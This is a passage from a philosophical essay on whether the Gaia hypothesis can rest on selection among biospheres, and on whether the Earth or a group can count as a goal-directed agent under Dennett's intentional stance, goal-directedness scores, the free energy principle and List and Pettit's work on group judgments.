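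Boyle asks why none of the collapses kills everything. If each collapse in this example had a 10 percent chance of ending all life, the planet would have about a 53 percent chance of reaching its first stable state. In Greenhouse World, a model that Lenton and colleagues describe, the system typically regained stability between 10 and 30 times before a total extinction. Sequential selection can therefore explain why a planet that still has life is usually stable, but explaining why it still has life requires luck or some further mechanism.

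### Remembering earlier trials

Rudy Arthur and Arwen Nicholson proposed such a mechanism in 2022. In their version, the species that survive a collapse are the starting point for the next trial. They compare the planet to a gas molecule wandering through connected boxes. If the boxes have volumes of 1, 10 and 100, the molecule will spend about 90 percent of its time in the largest, even though no force pulls it there. A large box represents a planetary condition that many different combinations of organisms can produce. Evolution can also enlarge the boxes, for example when organisms develop better ways to capture energy.

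Lenton describes how this works in a simulation called Tangled Nature. A few common species support one another, surrounded by many rare ones. Now and then a new mutant breaks up the core of common species, and extinctions follow until another core forms. Cores that improve the environment support larger populations, and large, diverse communities are harder for a mutant to invade. Later cores therefore last longer on average. This trend would disappear if collapses destroyed all trace of earlier states.

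*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, also by Arthur, uses a combination lock to show how much difference memory makes. The lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters. At one random combination per second, opening it would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stayed in place, it would take only about 10 minutes, even if we had to find the letters in order. Arthur replaces Lewontin's conditions with three that do not mention populations or reproduction: a thing's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough not to wipe out earlier progress.

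These conditions solve the population problem by definition, but they don't specify what the process progresses towards. Correct letters bring us closer to opening the lock, whereas on a planet whatever lasts stays in place, and this might be a state with very little life. The conditions are also so broad that Arthur applies them to the training of neural networks, where engineers choose the target in advance.

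He also uses the lock to argue that luck cannot explain a self-regulating Earth. A trillion planets making one random attempt each could be expected to open a lock with about 8 wheels, but not one with 23. The strength of this argument depends on how many wheels the lock for a habitable planet should have, which nobody knows. In Tyrrell's simulation, planets stayed habitable about as often as random attempts would open a lock with only one or two wheels.

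Critics also doubt the trend itself. Hermida and Okasha say that the link between diversity and stability is not straightforward enough to support the argument. Boyle adds that since supporters say the mechanism does not require life, they have to explain why lifeless planets have not developed similar regulation.

### Rival origins of life

Another approach is to look for other biospheres. All known organisms descend from a single ancestral population, which biologists call the last universal common ancestor. Doolittle suggests that life on the early Earth may have included other lineages that died out. If so, our lineage is the sole survivor of a population of lineages, and selection may have favoured it for its ability to last.

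Hermida and Okasha accept that this would be natural selection, but they think it happened too early to account for most of the features that Gaia is supposed to explain. Any rivals must have died out long before those features appeared. For example, selection among the first lineages can't have favoured a climate feedback that depends on land plants.

Hermida has proposed a larger population: every independent origin of life in the universe. Lineages that tend to preserve themselves would become more common among those still alive, like the planets in the table. If living planets often have stabilising feedbacks, this would explain why. It would not explain how the Earth acquired its own, because planets do not reproduce, so a successful one passes nothing on to another.

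### A changed class or a changed child

Hermida and Okasha's main reply to these proposals is that a selection explanation must be about a population. They illustrate this with an example from Elliott Sober. Suppose all the children in a class are unusually good at music. This could be because each child had intensive lessons from an early age, or because the school admits only children who pass a difficult music exam.

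The lessons explain why each child is good at music. Lewontin called this explanation transformational, because it describes how individuals change. The exam explains why the class contains these children instead of less musical ones, but it did not make any child more musical. Lewontin called explanations like this variational, because they depend on differences between individuals. Darwin's theory is variational, while Lamarck's, in which animals develop their organs by using them, is transformational.

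A variational explanation can apply to a population with only one member left. Selection could explain why the last dodo was flightless, because it could explain why the dodo population consisted of flightless birds rather than birds that could fly. Sequential selection explains why the Earth's biosphere has certain feedbacks when that same biosphere might have had others, but not why we have this biosphere rather than a different one, since there were never other biospheres to select from. It is therefore a transformational explanation, like the music lessons.

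Hermida and Okasha also argue that we could not tell selection from chance in a single case. Fit animals sometimes die young and unfit ones sometimes live long, but such accidents tend to average out in a large population, which cannot happen with only one biosphere. If a coin slightly biased towards heads is tossed once and lands on heads, we cannot tell whether the bias or luck was responsible. Likewise, a biosphere might acquire a helpful feedback but survive for some other reason.

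This is a serious problem, though their word for the hypothesis, "inscrutable", is a little strong. Suppose we knew that a feedback raised a planet's chance of survival from 50 to 90 percent and never did any harm. Of every 100 planets with the feedback, 90 would survive, including 50 that would have survived without it. A survivor would have a 40 in 90, or 44 percent, chance of owing its survival to the feedback. But we would have to get those survival rates from the physics of the feedback or from other planets, because we can't infer them from the Earth's survival alone.

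Hermida and Okasha concede that selection can act without reproduction or competition, and that transformational explanations can be good science. But they argue that these explanations do not show that the biosphere has adaptations.

### Whether Gaia needs Darwin's support

Lenton agrees that a single Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection at the level of the whole system. His defence is that selection among its parts can still explain how the whole changes. He makes the point with the Price equation, which in its general form also covers changes in the members themselves:

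Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* can be any trait, *w* is again relative fitness, and Δ*z* is how much each member changes. The first term is the effect of selection. For a single biosphere it is zero, because a population of one has no variation, so the second term accounts for all the change. But we can apply the equation again to the biosphere's parts, and split that change into selection among the parts and change within them. On Daisyworld, for instance, selection among daisies causes all the change in the planet's albedo, since no daisy changes colour.

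Lenton's best example of selection above the level of the organism is a simulation of microbes in connected flasks. Microbes in each flask shared the same conditions, so none gained an advantage over its neighbours by improving them. But communities that improved their flask grew denser, and more of their members spread into other flasks. Over time the whole network became better regulated. The flask communities are a real population of ecosystems, and individual selection within the flasks does not explain the result. Lenton and colleagues accept, however, that the mechanism works only for conditions that differ from place to place. Lovelock's argument began with the atmosphere, and the mechanism can't regulate a gas that mixes through all of it.

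Arthur and Wilkinson think the search for a Darwinian basis for Gaia is a mistake. They say Gaia must be consistent with natural selection, as it must be with chemistry, but nobody has to derive it from either. Similarly, biologists do not explain a peacock's tail with particle physics. If persistence explains something about the Earth, it does so whether or not biologists call it Darwinian.

They are right about the label. If the claim is only that the Earth tends to return to habitable conditions, evidence of feedbacks is enough. But Lovelock and Margulis also asked what methane and ammonia were for, and under the selection test, answering that question requires a history of selection. A defender of Gaia who gives up this history must also give up the planetary functions or defend them in some other way.

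Lenton proposes a test that would use a population of planets. Stars like the Sun brighten with age, so the zone in which a planet can have liquid water moves outwards. If living planets usually lose their life quickly, we should find them spread evenly across this zone. If life helps to keep planets habitable, we should find more of them near the inner edge, where the heat would otherwise have ended life. Finding more near the inner edge would show that biospheres tend to last, but not that selection among planets was the cause.

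### An organism that does not reproduce

Meynell and Lopez (2025), in *Gaia*, argue that the population objection shows only that the Earth is not a Darwinian individual, a member of a population that can evolve by natural selection. They think the Earth may still be an organism, because an organism is a system of different parts that work together to maintain the whole. On this view, an organism has to persist but need not reproduce.

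Meynell and Lopez compare the Earth to a human being together with the microbes in the gut. This combination works as a unit but does not reproduce as one, because people pick up many of their microbes from sources other than their parents. Different people can also have different species performing the same functions. Even so, it makes sense to say that the whole is adapted to digesting food. Meynell and Lopez suggest that the Earth could similarly display adaptations that arose through selection on its parts.

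The comparison is weaker than it looks, because humans reproduce. People whose bodies took in useful microbes may have had more children than others, so selection among humans could have shaped the partnership. The Earth has undergone no comparable selection. Meynell and Lopez successfully separate the question of whether the Earth is an organism from whether it has evolved by selection. But their argument then depends again on self-maintenance, and it is difficult to say what the Earth is maintaining and which of its states would count as failure.

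### Functions and a tendency to last

Only selection among biospheres would give the planet functions of its own. If many inhabited planets exist, and those with a certain climate feedback stay inhabited longer because of it, then that feedback has the function of keeping a planet habitable. Nobody has yet found a second inhabited planet, so for the Earth this is only a possibility. Competition between early lineages could also have produced functions, but only for features that existed at the time.

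Selection between cycles or ecosystems would give functions to them. In Boyle and colleagues' simulation, the short cycle's effect on the climate helped it outlast its rival, so we could reasonably call that effect the cycle's function. But the same effect destroyed the rival and left less of the nutrient in circulation, which makes it a poor candidate for a function of the planet.

Sequential selection doesn't give anything a function, because it never selects between things. It supports the expectation that a living planet will usually be in a stable state and, if the process has memory, would also support the stronger claim that the planet tends to become more stable as it ages. The stronger claim would be useful for prediction, but it gives little reason to expect any particular species to survive, because collapses are part of the process and a biosphere could persist after losing most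 of its current organisms.

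## Predictive success as the test: the intentional stance

Under the selection test, a group that formed last week has no goal, and the Earth's only biosphere has few functions, if any. Daniel Dennett's test does not depend on a system's history. He thought we are justified in saying that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent lets us predict its behaviour better than we otherwise could. He did not think there was a further question about whether it really has them.

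Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a thing, which he called stances. A chess computer illustrates all three:

- The physical stance uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. Someone who knew the state of every circuit could calculate the computer's next move, but it would take far too long.
- The design stance assumes that the thing does what its designer meant it to do. A user expects the undo button to take back a move, without knowing any electronics.
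- The intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. Its opponent works out the best available move and expects the computer to make it.

Dennett let natural selection take the designer's place, so doctors can adopt the design stance towards a heart. The biosphere has neither a designer nor a clear history of selection. We can model its chemistry and the growth of its organisms, which is a simplified version of the physical stance, or we can treat it as an agent. Treating it as an agent is justified only if doing so gives us predictions that we can't get from the models.

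The intentional stance is a bad way to predict how a stone falls. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that anyone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. The stance works better for the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

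### Real patterns

In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He used this argument to reject the conclusion, which the predictive test may suggest, that goals are just a convenience for whoever is making the prediction.

One of his examples was a picture of black and white stripes with random errors. Suppose it has 900 dots, so that listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, we can describe the stripes in a sentence and record the errors in about 73 bits. If 10 percent are wrong, the errors take about 422 bits, so describing the stripes still saves about half the bits. If half the dots are wrong, the stripes are gone and recording the errors takes all 900 bits.

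Goals can be patterns in behaviour in the same way. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, including every movement a stockbroker makes while ordering shares. They would still miss that the broker could have used many other words and finger movements to place the order, with the same effect on the market. The description "she wants to buy the shares" covers all of these possibilities.

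Dennett also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each treating different data points as errors, and that no further fact would make one of them right. His test can therefore justify more than one goal attribution for the same system.

### Fact, bias or useful heuristic

Okasha considers three ways to understand statements about goals in biology. They might state objective facts, reflect a human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, or be useful without being literally true.

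If these statements are objective facts, the processes that biologists call goal-directed should have something in common. Okasha doubts that they do, because knowing how a salmon finds its home stream doesn't help us understand how a tadpole becomes a frog. Psychologists have also found that people tend from a young age to see intention where there is none. *Portia* spiders, for example, take long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan the route in advance. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule about which way to turn, based on the horizontal lines they can see, so explaining the detours by a plan would misrepresent how the spiders hunt.

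Goal talk can be useful even when it is not literally true. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists may say the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. A bee probably has no such desire, but the statement correctly describes why the behaviour evolved. Okasha thinks such statements capture a real pattern, provided the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, which for an organism is its own fitness.

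Parasites can break this unity. The lancet liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climbing serves the fluke, although the ant still looks for food to keep itself alive. Genes can cause a similar conflict. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy all sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer sperm, but all the surviving sperm carry the X. A biologist who treated either animal as a single agent with one goal could not make sense of these cases.

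Such conflicts are fairly rare because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. Normal sperm and egg production, for example, gives each copy of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. The biosphere has nothing comparable to stop one species from spreading at the expense of the rest. If a few selfish genes make it misleading to treat a fly as one agent, treating millions of competing species as one agent is much more misleading.

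### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compared two explanations of how a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the first, the triangle is a device whose next move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. In the second, it is an agent that takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. They started with even odds and used Bayes' rule to update them as the triangle moved.

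When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. When it ran in circles, the device explanation was better by a factor of more than 200 million. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle changed its target partway, the agent explanation was better only if it allowed for changes of goal.

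The method also classified the triangle as a device when it followed the walls. But the only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the method did not test whether staying near a wall was the triangle's goal. The results show only which of the two explanations is better, and both may be poor. For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 percent probability that it was a device. Guessing that all four directions were equally likely would have predicted that path better than either explanation.

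### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random choice as the standard of comparison. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. They calculate a score in four steps:

1. Choose a decision and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Here the decision is which way to go, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
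2. For every possible level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
3. Pick whichever of these models best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, because entropy is a measure of randomness:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(*D* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

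Here π is the system's actual behaviour, and π′ is one of the models from step 2. *D* is the option the system takes, *s* is the information it has, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all its decisions, and E_π is the average over its actual behaviour.

For a single decision, the models make the probability of choosing each option proportional to e raised to the power β*U*, where *U* is the option's expected utility. When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the option with the highest expected utility becomes more likely.

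With two options, if the mouse goes towards the cheese a fraction *p* of the time, the formula simplifies to:

MEG = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.9, for example, the best model has a β of about 1.1. The score is 0.693 − 0.095 − 0.230, or about 0.37 nats. Nats are like bits but use natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
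| 0% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score measures how much evidence the behaviour provides against random choice. If a mouse finds the cheese in 18 of 20 trials, that record is about 1,600 times as probable under the best model as under coin-tossing.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither pattern looks accidental, but they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two. An outcome the system cannot affect always scores zero.

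They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best possible behaviour scored lower for that goal, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. This is a problem for Lovelock's later theory, because its target is so easy to reach that reaching it is weak evidence that the biosphere was aiming at anything.

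### A goal for everything

A goal attribution is trivial if it only has to be consistent with behaviour, because every system's behaviour fits some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites a classic result from research on inferring goals from behaviour, which is that any behaviour is optimal if every outcome has a utility of zero, since every action is then as good as any other. The paper adds that we could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

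A constant utility function scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure because, if all outcomes are equally good, the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance. It is harder to exclude a utility function that someone has written to match the behaviour, such as one that rewards a rock for lying where it lies. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes and leaving out the system's own actions, but someone must then choose the outcomes.

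One remedy is to penalise complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a goal's initial probability for each extra bit in its description. A goal that lists every movement a system makes is about as long as the record of those movements, so it compresses nothing. But the length of a description depends on the language. "Habitability" is one English word for a long list of ranges for temperature, acidity and oxygen. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity also cannot distinguish a system that pursues a goal well from one that pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible, because the two descriptions fit the same behaviour and are almost equally short.

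A better remedy is to change the circumstances and see whether the prediction still holds. Okasha describes a test that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. "It wants the food" and "it presses levers" predict the same behaviour only until the food becomes unappealing. A goal written to match past behaviour gives no guidance about new situations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the conditions in which they measure it, and that a false goal may predict well until those conditions change.

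We can also require, as Orseau and colleagues do, that a model with a goal predict better than one without. This test counts against attributing a goal when a simple mechanism predicts just as well. But the result depends on which mechanisms we think of and how much computing we can do. If we ignore computing time, a mechanical description never has to be much longer than a goal-based one, because it can include a program that works out what an agent with that goal would do. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest counting computing time as well as length. A goal attribution might then be justified for us but not for Dennett's Martians.

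Together these remedies exclude most silly goals. The second is the most important and the hardest to apply to a planet. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can calculate their score from observations alone, because it requires trying other behaviour in the same environment. We can do that for the Earth only in a simulation.

### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. They first consider the maze with the cheese removed. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese may behave exactly like one wandering about. Every behaviour in that maze scores zero, so the mouse's zero does not show that it has no interest in cheese.

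This is correct and limits what we can learn from an empty maze, but it does not show that goals are subjective. MacDermott and colleagues treat their score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not imply the lack of a goal. We can test whether the mouse wants cheese by putting some back in the maze.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection, that the same behaviour can fit many different goals, is more serious. A mouse that always runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. We could offer it cream cheese or bread, but each experiment leaves further possibilities open. The best reply is that we seldom need to distinguish all of them. Someone baiting a mousetrap with cheddar does not need to know whether the mouse wants cheese in general or only cheddar. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation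 that matters to us, we need not choose between them.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the networks don't contain goals, because networks can store the same solution in many different arrangements, and these had certainly learned different tasks.

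Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, and not the system alone. Abel and colleagues say something similar about agency in general. Before we can call something an agent, they say, we have to decide where its boundary lies, what counts as causing its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We might treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it.

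Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that the intentional stance makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and be at rest relative to its passengers, and both are facts about the train.

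The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically and describe the choice between them as arbitrary. They do suggest choosing the frame that predicts best. If we fix the boundary, the outcome and the rival models before looking at the results, then nobody's perspective determines whether the predictions succeed. Gaia's defenders have mostly adjusted the system and its target as the evidence came in instead.

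### Gaia as a system that infers

The most ambitious attempt to describe the Earth as an agent uses the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain and later extended to other systems. For anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, the principle distinguishes internal states, external states, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

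Because the inside and the outside influence each other through the blanket, the internal states usually carry information about the external ones. The theory treats this information as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for what is outside. Free energy, *F*, is then:

*F* = −ln *p*(*b*, μ) + KL[ *q*(η) ‖ *p*(η | *b*, μ) ]

Here *b* stands for the blanket, μ for the internal states and η for the external states. The term −ln *p*(*b*, μ) is small when the system is in a state typical for it. The KL term measures how far the belief *q* is from the correct probabilities, and it is never negative. A system that keeps *F* low therefore stays in its usual states and looks as if it has accurate beliefs. Friston words this carefully in *Life as we know it*, writing that internal states "will appear to have solved" the problem of inference.

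*Future climates* (2020) applied the theory to Gaia, with the metabolism of living things as the internal states and sunlight at the Earth's surface as the external ones. Rubin, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale*, then tested the idea in a simulation. They added random fluctuations to an existing model of the climate and carbon cycle. The total mass of living things served as the internal state, carbon dioxide as the active state, surface temperature as the sensory state, and net incoming sunlight as the external state.

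Rubin and colleagues ran the model 100 times for 200,000 years and used the second half of each run to find a formula that estimates sunlight from biomass. The estimates had a correlation of 0.882 with the real values. When they disconnected biomass from the carbon cycle, the correlation fell to 0.001. When they forced the surface temperature up to 47 °C, it returned to normal in about 750 years. They conclude that the biosphere and climate together have an elementary form of agency.

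The simulation demonstrates feedback well, but the language of inference adds little to it. Rubin and colleagues did not put any beliefs into the model, and the temperature would have recovered in the same way if nobody had calculated the estimates. In the model, biomass depends on temperature, and so does net sunlight, because ice reflects light. Biomass would therefore be expected to carry information about sunlight, as would a thermometer.

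One of their own checks supports this reading. They removed both terms through which biomass takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and the correlation was still 0.742. The relationship between biomass and sunlight had reversed, so Rubin and colleagues do not count this as the same kind of inference. But the check shows that biomass can track sunlight well without helping to control carbon dioxide. They also argue that their result goes beyond simple synchronisation because the internal states encode how uncertain the estimate is, but we could work out a margin of error for the thermometer too.

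The principle also applies very widely. According to *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, it describes any system stable enough for us to identify over time, which would include a rock. *The Markov blankets of life* offers a way to narrow it. Two pendulum clocks can come to swing in step, so that each carries information about the other, but each responds only to the present. Living systems can compare several options and select the one with the best expected result. This distinction is sensible, but it groups Rubin and colleagues' planet with the clocks, because the planet's carbon dioxide level changes according to current conditions and nothing in the model compares possible futures.

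Montgomery and Hipólito (2023), in *Resurrecting Gaia*, draw the boundary elsewhere. They treat the physical and chemical processes of the whole biosphere as internal states, and list the Earth's gravity and magnetic field among its active states. They regard Gaia as a perspective that can be more or less useful, but not false. By Dennett's test, a useful perspective has to make predictions that could fail, and it is hard to tell what theirs predicts. They say that if the free energy principle holds, people who know how dangerous climate change is should act to prevent it. Since people mostly have not, Montgomery and Hipólito diagnose humanity with "biophilia deficiency syndrome". A theory that can explain both action and inaction gives us no reason to expect one more than the other.

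### What could the biosphere do differently?

An agent needs options. A mouse can go left or right, and we know what each choice would lead to. The biosphere's options might be different amounts of plant growth or different levels of carbon dioxide, but nothing chooses among them for the planet as a whole, since each plant grows or dies according to local conditions. We could still treat the total as if it were a choice, as we treat a broker's many small movements as one decision to buy. Doing so is reasonable only if it gives better predictions than modeling the plants.

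Daisyworld is a fair test because we know all its equations. Suppose someone who has not seen them guesses that the planet's goal is to stay at 22.5 °C, the temperature at which daisies grow best. As the sun brightens from 0.8 to 1.2 times its standard level, the temperature stays within about 2.4 degrees of that guess. One number roughly predicts a temperature that would otherwise take four equations to calculate, so by Dennett's standard there is a real pattern here.

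But Daisyworld's equations also predict that the planet cools slightly as its sun brightens, which an agent aiming at 22.5 °C would have no reason to allow. The agent view and the equations differ much more in the variant with Ralph Keeling's heat-loving black plant. An agent that wanted a habitable planet would keep that plant from taking over, but in the equations it spreads until all life dies. Treating Daisyworld as an agent therefore fails when what helps an organism harms the planet, which is when its predictions would differ most from those of the feedback model.

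The Great Oxidation is a similar case from Earth's history. Competition between microbes easily explains why the oxygen producers spread despite the harm they did. Nobody could have predicted the change from the goal a defender of Gaia might attribute to the biosphere, an atmosphere that would later support animals, because that goal is chosen to match the outcome.

Goal talk can still help scientists decide what to look for. In 1987 Lovelock and three colleagues proposed that sulphur compounds from marine algae make clouds brighter and so cool the Earth, an idea that comes naturally to anyone who expects life to regulate the climate. This is the heuristic use that Okasha describes. Once scientists have proposed a mechanism, though, they have to measure how strongly the algae respond to warming and how much the clouds change, because they can't work out either from the goal.

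A proof by MacDermott and colleagues suggests that habitability is also the wrong goal to attribute. They show that if a system affects one outcome only through another, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome. Organisms affect the planet's habitability through its temperature and chemistry, so a suitable goal about temperature and chemistry will always predict their combined behaviour at least as well, and will usually be more informative. Rubin and colleagues cite evidence that the Earth's surface has stayed between 0 and 40 °C for about four billion years, and "it seeks habitability" predicts little more than that the temperature will stay in this range. It doesn't help us predict how much the carbon dioxide we are adding to the air will warm the planet, because the Earth would still be habitable after one degree of warming or six.

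## When several agents count as one

People, firms and AI agents, unlike plants, make plans and adjust them to one another's. If we know the goals of a group's members, we can already predict much of what the group will do. Attributing a goal to the group is useful only if it lets us predict more, or predict the same things much more simply. A collective agent is a group whose joint behaviour we can describe well as that of a single agent with its own goal.

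### Shared goals, compromises and goals that nobody holds

Suppose three neighbours are deciding how much to spend on a footpath. If each of them wants to spend £3,000, the group's goal is one they share. If they want to spend £1,000, £3,000 and £8,000, they might compromise on the average, £4,000, which is nobody's first choice. If they used the median instead, they would spend £3,000. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List calls such a summary of people's beliefs, desires or similar attitudes an aggregate attitude. He points out that a group has no aggregate attitude until someone chooses a rule for calculating it. An aggregate attitude also need not guide anyone's actions, since a pollster can average the opinions of people who have never met.

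A shared goal has more influence when everyone knows it is shared. List calls an attitude common if every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. People who will join a protest only if others do may all want the government to go, but stay home until they know the others want it too.

False beliefs about one another can make a group behave as if it had a goal that no member holds. List cites research on university students, who tend to think that others are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are. Imagine a party where every guest would rather drink less but thinks everyone else wants to drink. An observer could predict the evening quite well by assuming that the party wants to get drunk. The observer could also predict it from the guests' mistaken beliefs, which, unlike the group goal, suggest that the drinking may stop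 if a few people admit what they would prefer.

List uses the term "corporate attitude" for a belief or desire that a group holds as an agent in its own right. He defines an agent as any system that has beliefs about its surroundings and desires about how they should be, and can act on those desires in line with its beliefs. He defines beliefs and desires by what they do in the system, so an organisation's beliefs may be spread across many people and procedures. For example, a country can act on what its intelligence services believe even if most citizens have never thought about the matter.

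### Three judges and a contract

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) examines how a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. In its main example, taken from legal scholarship, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
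|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes only on liability, the defendant is not liable. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, the defendant is liable, although two of the three judges reject liability.

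A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. Suppose three people own the company they work for, and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each owner doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two to one, and the company will make the sacrifice.

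List and Pettit proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered every voting procedure that meets three requirements:

- It works for any combination of rational individual judgments.
- It treats all members alike.
- It settles each question using only the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

None of these procedures can guarantee that the group's judgments will be rational. List and Pettit call the judgments rational if the group accepts either a claim or its negation but never both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

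To be rational in this sense, a group must therefore relax one of the requirements. It can give someone the final say, as many companies do with their directors. It can vote on the premises and derive everything else from them, though members may disagree about which questions are the premises. Or the members can talk until they can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose views are consistent.

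### What the dilemma shows about group minds

Suppose the court votes on the premises, and Judge 2 comes to agree with Judge 1 that there was a contract but no breach. The judges' individual verdicts stay the same, with two against liability and one for it. But now only Judge 3 thinks there was a breach, so the court clears the defendant. We therefore can't predict the court's ruling from the judges' individual verdicts alone. List concludes that we can't reduce a group's attitude on a question to its members' attitudes on that question, and that we need their attitudes on all the connected questions.

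However, we don't need anything beyond the judges and their procedure. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests empirically whether the dilemma commits social science to group minds, and finds no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions. That seems right for the three judges. A spreadsheet could combine their answers in the same way, and nobody would say it had a goal.

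The case for treating a group as an agent is stronger when the group has to act consistently over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well oppose the cuts, and the party must then either overrule the majority or take back an earlier promise. If a party regularly keeps its commitments consistent, we may predict its decisions better from its record than from a new poll of its members. By Dennett's test, that is a reason to treat the party as an agent.

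But members can manipulate the procedure. If the court votes on the premises, Judge 1 can get the defendant cleared by voting insincerely that there was no valid contract. The court would then find that there was no valid contract, although two of its three judges think there was. Judge 1's goal, rather than any goal of the court, explains this finding.

### Groups without a procedure

Courts, companies and parties mostly have procedures that someone set up, so they are only partly undesigned. List thinks a group needs a suitable structure to be an agent, and that the people who happen to be in Times Square don't have one. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a group is an agent. We have independent reasons to expect beliefs and desires in a human being, but with a group we have only its organisation and behaviour. He regards a stampede, for example, as a catastrophic result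 of individual reactions.

Still, List's definition does not require anyone to have planned the procedure. Villagers who share a well might fall into the habit of drawing less water when the level drops and shunning anyone who takes too much. If this habit kept their use in line with the supply, it would serve the same purpose as a written rule. But without a charter or minutes to consult, we would have to judge from the villagers' behaviour whether the village manages its well or each villager just fears the neighbours.

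### Comparing two models of a group

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test that doesn't depend on a formal procedure. They call a group a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. This extends Dennett's approach from individuals to groups. The test has four steps:

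1. Build a detailed model of the members and their surroundings. Each member has a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do, and adapts it to its circumstances and to the other members' policies.
2. Build a simpler model in which a single agent takes the members' place.
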